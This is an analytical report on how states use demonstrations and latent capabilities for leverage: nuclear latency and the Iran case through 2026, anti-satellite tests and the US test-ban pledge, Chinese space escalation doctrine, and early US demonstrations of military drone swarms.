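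In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use a mathematical model of two rival states, built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to ask when a government should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. They give three reasons for doing so. A much stronger state can reveal a weapon as a substitute for military pressure, so that its rival realises how far behind it is. This works only if the rival notices the display and changes its estimate of the gap. Between states of similar strength, a defender can reveal a weapon to reduce risk, by making its rival reconsider gambling on a confrontation. A state can also reveal a weapon to compensate for setbacks elsewhere, and Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its poor performance in Ukraine.

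These are conclusions from a model, and Mahnken is more sceptical about revealing weapons in a crisis. Mahnken argues that confusion makes displays hard to control by then and that a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict, so revealing it in peacetime is likely to work better. The disagreement partly reflects different aims. Waiting for a crisis gives a rival less time to develop a countermeasure, but a government that wants to influence years of military planning has to reveal its weapon earlier.

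A display of capability may also be the politically safer choice in peacetime. Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an early treatment of the subject, considers demonstrations of capability generally free of the political risks that often come with demonstrations of intention. The Soviet reaction to Reagan's missile defence announcement is a reason for caution about that rule, because Soviet leaders immediately saw a hostile intention behind it even though the capability did not yet exist.

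Mahnken also doubts that the United States could repeat its Cold War approach against China. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, so the United States could afford to provoke competition even where staying ahead meant outspending the Soviet Union. Against China, it would need displays that cost China far more to answer than they cost the United States to stage.

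## Nuclear programmes that stop short of a bomb

The United States had stealth aircraft and missile defences to display, but a state with nuclear latency has no finished nuclear weapon, so any influence its nuclear programme gives it comes from what it could build. Political scientists have studied this more closely than any other case of influence from an unbuilt weapon.

A state that wants a bomb has to get fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft. Getting the material is by far the hardest part. It takes either enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, or reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so a state can own them openly without making its intentions clear.

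*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) counts 33 countries that have developed this technology since the 1940s, at about 250 sites. According to Lodgaard's review, 13 of these countries got no further than laboratory quantities of material, ten became able to make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built weapons.

American intelligence recognised early that a state could gain influence from being able to build a bomb, even if it didn't build one. A 1975 CIA assessment, quoted in *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018), predicted that states would exploit "their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities". Two years later, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that whether it had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".

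### Threatening to build and promising not to

Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studies how weaker states have used latency to get concessions from the United States. This is mostly compellence rather than deterrence. Schelling thought compellence needed momentum, and a growing nuclear programme has some, because the state keeps getting closer to a bomb while the other side refuses to make concessions.

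The United States has reasons to make concessions to stop a state from building nuclear weapons. A few of them would let a weak enemy offset much of American conventional strength, and a nuclear-armed ally might drag the United States into a local war. But it will make concessions only if it believes that the state would build a bomb if refused and would not build one if satisfied. A state with a research reactor but no way of making fissile material will struggle to make the threat believable, while nobody expects a state that is already assembling a warhead to stop.

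Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes a credibility dilemma for states that use a nuclear programme to bargain. Each technical step towards a bomb strengthens the threat to build one, but it also means the state has to give up more to show that it intends to stop. Large programmes are also hard to halt once they are well under way. Volpe concludes that a state bargains best at a middle stage, which begins when it can first make fissile material.

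Some invented numbers show why the leverage peaks in the middle. Suppose a bomb in the state's hands would cost the United States 100. By making concessions, the United States buys a reduction in the risk of a bomb, so the most it should pay is

100 × (chance of a bomb if it refuses − chance of a bomb if it pays)

| The state's capacity | Chance of a bomb if the US refuses | Chance of a bomb if the US pays | Most the US should pay |
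|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor only | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Newly able to make fissile material | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Close to a finished weapon | 95% | 75% | 20 |

The programme closest to a weapon is the most alarming, but it gains less than half as much in concessions as the intermediate one, because concessions do so little to stop it.

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that some states have won concessions this way but many have failed. The book compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and the 2017 article also covers South Korea. During the Cold War, Japan threatened to keep its civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions while it bargained for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. West Germany wanted more military help and firmer American commitments to defend it. Both countries relied on American protection,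 which probably made it easier to believe that they would forgo nuclear weapons if they got what they wanted.

In the early 1970s South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium capability to keep American troops from leaving, and sought a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote that South Korea had to understand that its whole security and political relationship with the United States was at risk. South Korea gave up the plant. Seeking a capability short of a bomb had exposed it to pressure before it had much to bargain with.

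North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy assistance. In the early 2000s it gave visiting Americans a tour of its plutonium facilities and handed a glass jar of plutonium metal to one of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. "Now you have seen our deterrent," a North Korean official said, though the visitors had not seen a weapon. The display was good evidence that North Korea could make plutonium, but it did not show whether the country would stop there, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

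Iran opened talks in 2003 because other governments had discovered its secret nuclear facilities and it wanted to ward off a preventive attack. A former spokesman for its negotiators later described the strategy as "turning threats into opportunities".

These cases fit Volpe's theory, but it is hard to separate the effect of latency from everything else that allies and enemies bargain over. The strategy also works only if the target still opposes the spread of nuclear weapons. President Trump has at times endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb, and threatening to build one would give Japan no leverage over a US government that welcomed it.

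### When latency deters

Fuhrmann is more interested in whether latency can prevent an attack. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the theoretical chapter of the book, describes three ways in which it might:

- In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens to build a bomb if a rival does something it opposes. In 1961 the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them.
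- In deterrence by delayed attack, the state would build a bomb during a war and then use it. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could have a crude device within a year.
- In deterrence by doubt, the rival is not sure whether the state already has a bomb.

Iraq's case shows that uncertainty about whether a country has a bomb can be a weak deterrent. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had started a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. The coalition still launched its ground attack in February and won in four days.

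The Iraqi case also illustrates the main problem with all three strategies, which is that the punishment may come too late. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a state that falls that quickly has no time to build a bomb. An attacker's leader who expects to leave office before the victim arms itself may not care about the threat. A state that carries out the threat by building a bomb also risks sanctions and the loss of allies. Making the threat may even provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

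Fuhrmann argues that three conditions improve the odds of deterrence. The state needs working enrichment or reprocessing plants, and its rivals need to know about them. Of the 18 countries that pursued enrichment with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Iran uses, only seven succeeded, and those seven took 15 years on average to produce a large plant. A state that already has such a plant can therefore be more than a decade ahead of a state starting from nothing.

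An active plant also gets more attention than unused know-how. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on fissile material and worrying other governments. In 1983 the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced that the country had enriched uranium. The difference in concern, despite similar capacity, is some evidence for the value of demonstrations.

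The stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody could have expected Japan to build a bomb in response. Finally, deterrence by proliferation requires restraint, meaning that a state must convince others it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. It can do this, for example, by complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives that has no civilian use. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, since a rival that feels sure there is no bomb may see a chance to attack before there is one.

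Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about how close to a bomb a state should get. Volpe thinks that promises of restraint become too hard to make convincing once a state can make both fissile material and weapons. Fuhrmann thinks that getting technically closer usually helps, provided the state can still show restraint. They disagree partly because they study different situations. A state demanding a concession has to offer something convincing in return, while a state that only wants to avoid invasion may just need others to fear what it would do. But both accept that technical progress is of little use to a state whose rivals no longer believe it will hold back.

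### What the evidence shows

In the main statistical test described in his 2024 talk on the book, Fuhrmann examined what happened between pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure the similarity of their foreign policies. Similarity rose by 8 to 12% over at least the next six years when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, but fell by 10 to 32% when that state was racing for a bomb.

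Other tests gave similar results. States that combined the technology with restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. The United States eventually stationed more troops in those that were its allies. Without restraint, having the technology deterred crises less reliably and brought a significant risk of preventive attack.

Voting at the UN is very different from deciding whether to go to war, and rivals may vote more alike because their relations were already improving. Having less hostile neighbours may also make it easier for states to show restraint, and could itself explain some of the benefit. Fuhrmann compared similar cases before and after the change to reduce such problems, but only 33 countries ever had the technology.

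Fuhrmann also had to classify each programme by what the state was doing, although deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Even officials of the same rival state can disagree, as Israel's have about Iran's intentions. For this reason, Fuhrmann treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. The case studies show that leaders in countries such as Brazil, Japan and Spain thought latency gave them influence, but they don't show whether the countries those leaders hoped to influence agreed.

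Some scholars doubt that latency deters much. Mehta and Whitlark, who also studied the question statistically, concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". The British strategist Michael Quinlan objected that leaders everywhere would need unusual foresight to be deterred by a bomb not yet built. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz expected latent states to rush to arm in a crisis, each afraid that another would get a bomb first.

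Many of these objections were made against a proposal for nuclear disarmament in which every nuclear power would dismantle its weapons and keep only the ability to rebuild them. Latency can be a poor substitute for an arsenal and still be better than having no nuclear capability. Fuhrmann himself concedes that a state would probably have to be within days of a bomb for latency to help against a fast invasion aimed at toppling its government.

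### Iran's steps towards a bomb

Iran is the most complete example of a state advancing in visible stages. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, attacking it would be "foolhardy". Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, and no state openly bombed the country's enrichment plants for the next 23 years. Deterrence may explain this, but so may doubts about whether bombing would work and hopes for a negotiated settlement.

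The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, which is suitable for power-station fuel, and put its programme under close surveillance. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions and could keep enriching. This was the clearest benefit Iran ever got from its latency, and it came from accepting limits on a capacity it had already shown. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the cap in 2019, and in 2021 it enriched uranium to 20% and then to 60%, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

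These percentages make the last step look larger than it is. Enrichment removes atoms of uranium-238, the common isotope, and leaves uranium-235. Uranium at an enrichment of x has (1 − x)/x atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 |
| 3.67% (2015 cap) | 26 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 60% | 0.7 |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.1 |

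Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. To enrich it to the 2015 cap, centrifuges must remove about 114 of them. Going from 60% to 90% means removing less than one more. This calculation ignores the uranium-235 lost during enrichment, but it shows why 60% material is so close to bomb fuel. As Iran enriched further, each step left its rivals less time to respond to the next.

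The higher enrichment levels strengthened Iran's threat but gained it little else. The Biden administration opened talks in 2021 on restoring the agreement, and Iran rejected a draft in 2022. By late 2024, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), Iran could have made the fuel for one weapon in two weeks or less. It would probably have needed at least several more months to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

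Iran did offer some restraint. On 16 November 2024 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had started preparing to stop increasing its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) judged that Iran could easily reverse this and that it deserved no reward. Five days after the inspection, the IAEA's governing board censured Iran. The episode fits Volpe's argument, because a pause that might have been a valuable concession at 3.67% enrichment counted for little at 60%.

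Two months before the first attack, Fuhrmann (2025) judged in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but not the reputation for restraint. Some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful (UN News, 2025).

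On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June and the visit never took place. The United States joined the campaign, striking Iran's main nuclear sites. The IAEA calculated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

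The strikes damaged the plants but left other governments knowing much less about the uranium. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but afterwards they could return only to undamaged sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on a way to resume full inspections, but Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that Iran cancelled the deal after the IAEA passed another resolution criticising it in November.

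On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump has long insisted that the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. The heaviest fighting wound down in April without a settlement. After three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of the programme had barely changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

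The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kg was, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi had said in October that the agency saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister refusing inspectors access to those sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

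Iran's latency therefore failed to deter two attacks. The second came when its rivals were less certain about its stockpile than before, when deterrence by doubt should have been strongest. The same uncertainty may have made them more willing to attack. Fuhrmann's theory also held that operating plants are less likely targets, because they are dispersed and bombing them could spread radioactive material. Iran's plants were operating, and one of them, Fordow, lay deep under a mountain, but they were still attacked in June 2025.

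### The commitment problem behind preventive attacks

Governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear facilities in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000, according to a database by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that the alternative was to sit by while Iraq made atomic bombs.

Fearon traced such attacks to a rising state's commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to compensate its rival.

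Suppose two states have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war would settle the division of everything that remains and would cost each side 20. The stronger state has a 90% chance of winning this year. If its rival gets a bomb, that chance falls to 10% next year. Fighting now is worth this much to the stronger state:

0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160

The rising state could hand over the whole 100 this year to avoid a war. But next year it could gain 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 by fighting, so it will not give up more than 30 then. The most it can credibly offer over the two years is 130, so the stronger state attacks.

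Both states would do better with a deal than with the attack. A deal that gave the stronger state slightly more than 160 in total would leave the rising state with almost 40, while the rising state's expected payoff from a war now is zero (0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0). But this deal requires the rising state to hand over more than 60 next year, and once it has a bomb it has no reason to do so.

Peace is possible if the rising state can limit the shift by binding itself so that its rival would still have a better than 40% chance of winning next year, because it can then credibly offer the rival more than 60 that year. Slowing the shift also helps, because the rising state can compensate its rival for small losses as they occur.

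By late 2024 Iran was within weeks of having fuel for a bomb, so the feared shift in power looked both large and fast. Iran offered restraint, but could undo it too easily to change that impression. Iran also had little reason to trust promises from the United States, which had abandoned an earlier agreement limiting the programme, so a larger concession might have brought only temporary relief.

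This explains why Iran was in danger, but not why Israel attacked in June 2025 rather than a year earlier. An attacker also has to believe that its strike will work and that it can bear the retaliation. Japan has been close to a bomb for decades without being attacked, which suggests that how fast the balance of power could shift matters mainly to governments that already fear the state that would gain.

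### Four conditions for a controllable ladder

An escalation ladder is controllable if both sides can still stop before a war. Iran's experience and the research on latency suggest four conditions for this: the rival can see each rung, the climbing state cannot easily skip one, enough time passes between rungs for the rival to respond, and the state can climb back down. The set is this report's own synthesis, drawn from a small number of cases. The conditions could apply to any programme that advances in stages, including frontier AI development.

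A rival that can see what a state has done can respond to that instead of to its own worst fears. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). While inspectors had access, Iran's rivals could follow its stockpile almost to the kilogram. But they learned about the plant at Isfahan, another step towards a weapon, only the day before the bombing. The strikes then made the remaining steps much harder to see.

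The steps towards a bomb give other states little warning if a country can jump from an early step straight to a weapon. That jump is difficult because a bomb needs fissile material, which takes large, specialised plants to make. But a country with a hidden plant could bypass the steps that others are watching, and hidden plants are hard to rule out once a country can build its own centrifuges, as Iran can.

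A country's rivals need enough time between its steps towards a bomb to detect each one, decide what it means and try something short of force. Sanctions and negotiations take months or years. When Iran enriched uranium only to 3.67%, its rivals had time for both, but once it could make bomb fuel in two weeks, they had almost none. Building a warhead would have taken months more, but that work can take place in small buildings that inspectors may never see.

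The two sides can bargain over a nuclear programme because it can be scaled back. The 2015 agreement showed that a state can do this without giving up the whole programme, though it keeps the knowledge of how to enrich uranium. Finished weapons are much harder to give up, and South Africa is the only country to have dismantled bombs that it built itself. A state can also undo a step down, as the pause that Iran offered in November 2024 showed. A step down therefore reassures a rival only if undoing it would take long enough for the rival to notice and respond. Shipping enriched uranium abroad is more reassuring in this respect than promising to stop making more.

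## Anti-satellite tests and the pledges that followed

Iran offered restraint before it had a weapon, whereas the United States shot down one of its own satellites with a missile in 2008 and promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of that kind again. The promise covers direct-ascent missiles, which are launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hit a satellite without entering orbit. China, India and Russia have also destroyed satellites this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* notes that no state has used such a missile against another state's satellite.

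Outsiders can check these anti-satellite tests far more easily than they could check the Homing Overlay Experiment, because a shattered satellite leaves fragments that any country with suitable radars can track. A state would therefore struggle to fake a hit or hide one.

### Four tests

Between the first Soviet anti-satellite test in 1968 and the spring of 2022 there were 16 destructive tests worldwide, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). These are the four most recent:

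| Date | State | Target | Altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | 865 km | Over 3,500 pieces |
| 20 February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed reconnaissance satellite | About 250 km | About 175 |
| 27 March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | About 280 km | Roughly 130 |
| 15 November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite | About 480 km | Over 1,500 |

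Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all anti-satellite testing, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The Chinese test produced about half of the total. Its fragments also stay in orbit longest, because there is hardly any air at 865 km to slow them. Most debris from 250 km falls back within months.

China said nothing about its test for 12 days, and then said that it was not aimed at any country. SpaceNews reported that the analyst Dean Cheng nonetheless called the test the embodiment of China's philosophy of space deterrence, which requires a state to show capability and will and to communicate its message. China showed capability with the test but communicated much less, since it named no action that it wanted anyone to avoid. Its message to other governments was much clearer in the Taiwan Strait crisis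 of 1995 and 1996. Carter describes how China fired missiles and held live-fire exercises less than 100 miles from Taiwan while its defence minister warned foreign forces not to interfere with reunification.

The United States said it shot down USA-193 because the satellite was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. Many observers suspected that the United States was responding to China. The Navy used an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor that its ships already carried, so the shot showed that a weapon in service could also destroy a satellite.

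India was the most open about its purpose. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the test on television the same day, and the government said the capability would help deter threats to India's satellites. Russia insisted that the debris from its test endangered nobody, although the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter. Russia attached no demand to the test, which took place three months before it invaded Ukraine.

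### How much a hit tells a rival

The Federation of American Scientists considers anti-satellite tests poor signals because the debris threatens every satellite that crosses its path, including the tester's own. A state therefore cannot direct the threat at one adversary and may alienate its friends. The Federation also argues that rivals learn little from a hit, because they already know that a state with good missile defences has most of the technology for an anti-satellite weapon.

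The two kinds of weapon use the same rockets, guidance and sensors. A missile can rise roughly half as far as it can fly horizontally. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that reaches a speed v can fly a horizontal distance of at most v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and rises v²/2g if fired straight up. A missile with a range of 2,000 km can therefore reach satellites at about 1,000 km. A satellite is also an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable path and seldom carries decoys. But nearly all existing interceptors fall far short of geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, which many of the satellites that warn of nuclear attack occupy.

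In this sense, a missile-defence programme gives a state a latent anti-satellite capability, much as an enrichment plant gives it a latent nuclear one, and rivals can already learn something about the threat to satellites from a successful missile intercept. The essay's argument is therefore convincing for the United States in 2008 and fairly convincing for Russia in 2021. It is weaker for China in 2007, because China had not yet shown that it could intercept a missile in space. Foreign governments probably learned more from China's test than from the other three.

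### Deterred or spurred to build

None of the four tests is known to have deterred a rival from any action. The evidence that they encouraged competition is stronger, though still circumstantial. American strategists had given little thought to defending satellites since the Cold War, but they began planning for it after 2007. Indian defence officials started talking publicly about an Indian anti-satellite weapon. The United States set up a separate Space Force in 2019, and by 2026 Secure World Foundation was following work on weapons and techniques for attacking space systems in 13 countries. Governments had other reasons for these steps, mainly that their armed forces now depend heavily on satellites.

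China also kept building anti-satellite weapons after the outcry over its first test, though the outcry may have affected how it tests them. The Washington Times (2024) describes a report which found that the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), seemed to change their plans after 2007. Their next anti-satellite test, in July 2014, left no debris.

The closest case to a country demonstrating a weapon and then hinting that it might use it is Russia's behavior during the war in Ukraine. After the invasion, Western companies supplied Ukraine with satellite images and internet connections. In October 2022, less than a year after Russia's anti-satellite test, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in this way could become legitimate targets. The companies carried on, and Russia did not shoot at their satellites. Russia was trying to stop something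 already under way, which Schelling called compellence and which is harder than deterrence. It failed even though nobody doubted that Russia could hit a satellite.

No state has attacked another's satellites with a missile, but shared dependence on satellites explains this restraint at least as well as deterrence by anti-satellite weapons does. The restraint also held between 1968 and 2007, when far fewer countries had shown that they could carry out such an attack. *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarises a study which found that American reliance on satellites makes them a tempting target, but that China may become more cautious as its own forces come to rely on space.

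### The Chinese ladder

Chinese military authors treat displaying a weapon as the mildest step in a graded series. The best-known source for their thinking is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook written collectively by prominent PLA scholars, with editions from 1987, 2001, 2013 and 2020. It does not set official policy. The 2013 edition allows for limited operations in space as a warning or punishment, to stop an opponent from escalating. The PLA's National Defense University wrote the 2020 edition, according to China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*. The institute, part of the US Air Force, translated that edition by machine and warns readers to expect errors, so fine distinctions in the English text deserve some caution.

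The fullest account of the series in English is by Cheng (2018), in *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence*, who draws on PLA teaching materials and textbooks. They describe four steps for a crisis:

1. Displays of space forces and weapons, in peacetime or as a crisis begins. The state publicises its forces in the media and may invite foreign military attachés to watch a weapons test.
2. Military space exercises, if the opponent does not change course. These include missile-defence tests, tests by anti-satellite units and computer simulations.
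3. Deployments, once the opponent seems to be preparing for war. The state moves satellites or launches more of them to gain a local advantage.
4. "Space shock and awe strikes" on the opponent's satellites, ground stations or data links, as a last warning before full-scale war.

The fourth step is an attack. In Western usage, deterrence would usually have failed by then, but the Chinese term *weishe* covers compelling an opponent as well as dissuading one. Cheng also stresses that China would threaten satellites to influence events on Earth, such as what the United States does about Taiwan, and cares less about preventing hostile acts in space for their own sake.

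A demonstration without deployment can never get past the second step of this ladder, and according to the texts, an opponent may ignore it. China's parades of military drones belong on the lowest step too. By the reasoning of one PLA journal article that Cheng cites, some civilian achievements, such as repairing a satellite in orbit, also belong there because they have military uses. Almost any advance in space could then count as a threat, so a rival would struggle to tell which ones are meant as messages.

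The 2007 test fits the ladder badly because there was no crisis, China invited nobody to watch, and it admitted the test only after the American press had reported it. A better example from Cheng is China's public announcement in 2018 of a missile-defence test, which used an interceptor thought to share parts with its anti-satellite weapons. This let China display the capability without destroying a satellite. Cheng also says China has demonstrated a weapon that can reach geosynchronous orbit, but the Federation of American Scientists sees no evidence that any state has an operational one.

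The two middle steps also give an opponent a reason to strike first. PLA authors value exercises and deployments partly because they prepare the force to fight if deterrence fails, so an opponent who sees satellites moving into position cannot know whether this is a warning or the start of an attack. Some Chinese authors discuss blocking an orbit with debris, or destroying one of China's own satellites to show that it could destroy others, but warn that either could damage the satellites of countries outside the conflict.

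### The American pledge

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests. Canada made the same pledge in May, and Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France were among the states that followed later that year. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023). Of the four states that have destroyed satellites with these missiles, only the United States has made the pledge.

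On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. The resolution is not legally binding (Foye and Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). It describes the commitment as "an urgent, initial measure" towards preventing an arms race in space (quoted in *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important*, The Diplomat, 2022). By October 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that voted for the resolution had made the commitment themselves.

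In a joint statement (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2022), China, Russia and five other states called the commitment a step in the right direction but insufficient, with "significant omissions". Russia and China have long worried more about American missile defence and weapons in orbit than about anti-satellite tests, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In its 2022 announcement, the United States criticised the Chinese and Russian tests without mentioning its own or India's.

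### What the pledge costs

Critics can reasonably say that the United States gave up something it no longer needed. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which supports a test ban, argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime. The United States can also keep testing the same technology against missiles.

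A state that has never tested a weapon loses far more from a ban on testing than one that has, because the first successful test does the most to convince observers that the weapon works. In the Bayesian calculation used earlier for the Homing Overlay Experiment, a pass in a strict test raised an observer's belief that the weapon works from 20% to 91%, a gain of 71 percentage points. If the observer is already 95% sure, the same result raises that belief only to 99.9%, a gain of about 5 points.

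This gives latecomers a reason to test before a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and India first tested one in 1974. Many analysts linked India's 2019 anti-satellite test to that experience.

China and Russia have also proved their weapons, so by the same reasoning they would give up little by making the pledge. Their refusal suggests that they object mainly to what the United States would remain free to do. The American pledge is also a little more informative than how little the United States gave up would imply, because two states in a similar position chose not to make it.

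Defenders of the pledge reply to the critics that it can change what other states regard as acceptable. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, saw it as opening new ways to promote norms in space. The State Department stressed that many parties could verify a breach and attribute it, and SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground* quotes its hope that the resolution might eventually lead to a binding agreement. Another test would now embarrass the United States in a way that it did not in 2008, because dozens of governments have made the same promise at its request, and 26 aerospace companies have backed an end to such tests, according to *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*. Nobody has specified a penalty, though, so any further consequences would depend on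 how other states chose to respond.

The pledge also helped the United States diplomatically. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* notes that Washington had often been on the defensive in UN votes about which objects count as space weapons. When the United States proposed rules for behaviour instead, China and Russia had to explain why they opposed one of those rules.

It is unclear whether the norm has prevented any test. No state is known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test in the four years after the pledge, but there were only four such tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in four years would be e^(−4 × 4/15), or about 34%, even without a pledge. There was also an 11-year gap between the American and Indian tests, when no such norm existed.

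### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge covers only tests that create debris, so a state that has made it may still own anti-satellite missiles, build more, use them in a war and run tests that leave no debris, like China's in 2014. It therefore gives a rival some assurance about debris but almost none about attack. The United States could also reverse its pledge immediately, because its ships already carry the interceptors.

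The pledge also does not cover jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signals, or spoofing, which imitates them. It does not cover cyberattacks, lasers or satellites that manoeuvre close to others either. These methods matter most at present, whereas the kind of test the pledge restricts was already rare. Secure World Foundation found that states fighting wars were using only non-destructive means against space systems, and CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes large-scale jamming by Russia and Iran and increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites.

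Weapons in orbit may soon be the largest gap in the pledges. President Trump wants the space-based interceptors of his "Golden Dome" missile shield working before his term ends in January 2029, according to The Star's *US weighs offensive space tactics as China satellite rivalry intensifies* (2026), and Beijing has warned that the project could turn space "into a battlefield". An interceptor already in orbit is not a direct-ascent weapon, so the United States could destroy a satellite with one in a test without breaking its pledge. The Federation of American Scientists proposes closing this gap by banning every test that creates debris, wherever the weapon starts from.

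## AI-flown fighters and drone swarms

A test of military AI gives outsiders much less evidence than a missile test that destroys a satellite, whose fragments other countries can track. Outsiders usually have only a video, a press release and whatever officials tell reporters. The United States has publicised several such AI tests since 2017, and China has paraded uncrewed weapons in Beijing. The Americans who ran the tests often wanted to persuade their own pilots and engineers, and rivals were at most a secondary audience.

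### Perdix and AlphaDogfight

In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The Department of Defense announced the test the following January, after the CBS programme *60 Minutes* featured it. According to the announcement, the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and "healed" the swarm when drones joined or left it.

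The test was good evidence about the hardware, since drones built entirely from commercial parts survived ejection from the fighters' flare dispensers at Mach 0.6 and −10°C. The more important claim was about the software. William Roper, whose office ran the test, said the drones shared "one distributed brain" and had no leader, rather than following a program written in advance. Video of 103 drones flying together cannot confirm this, because drones on pre-planned routes could look much the same. An outside observer could have checked by switching off a few drones at random and watching how the rest responded. The announcement also contains nothing about jamming, enemy fire or finding a target.

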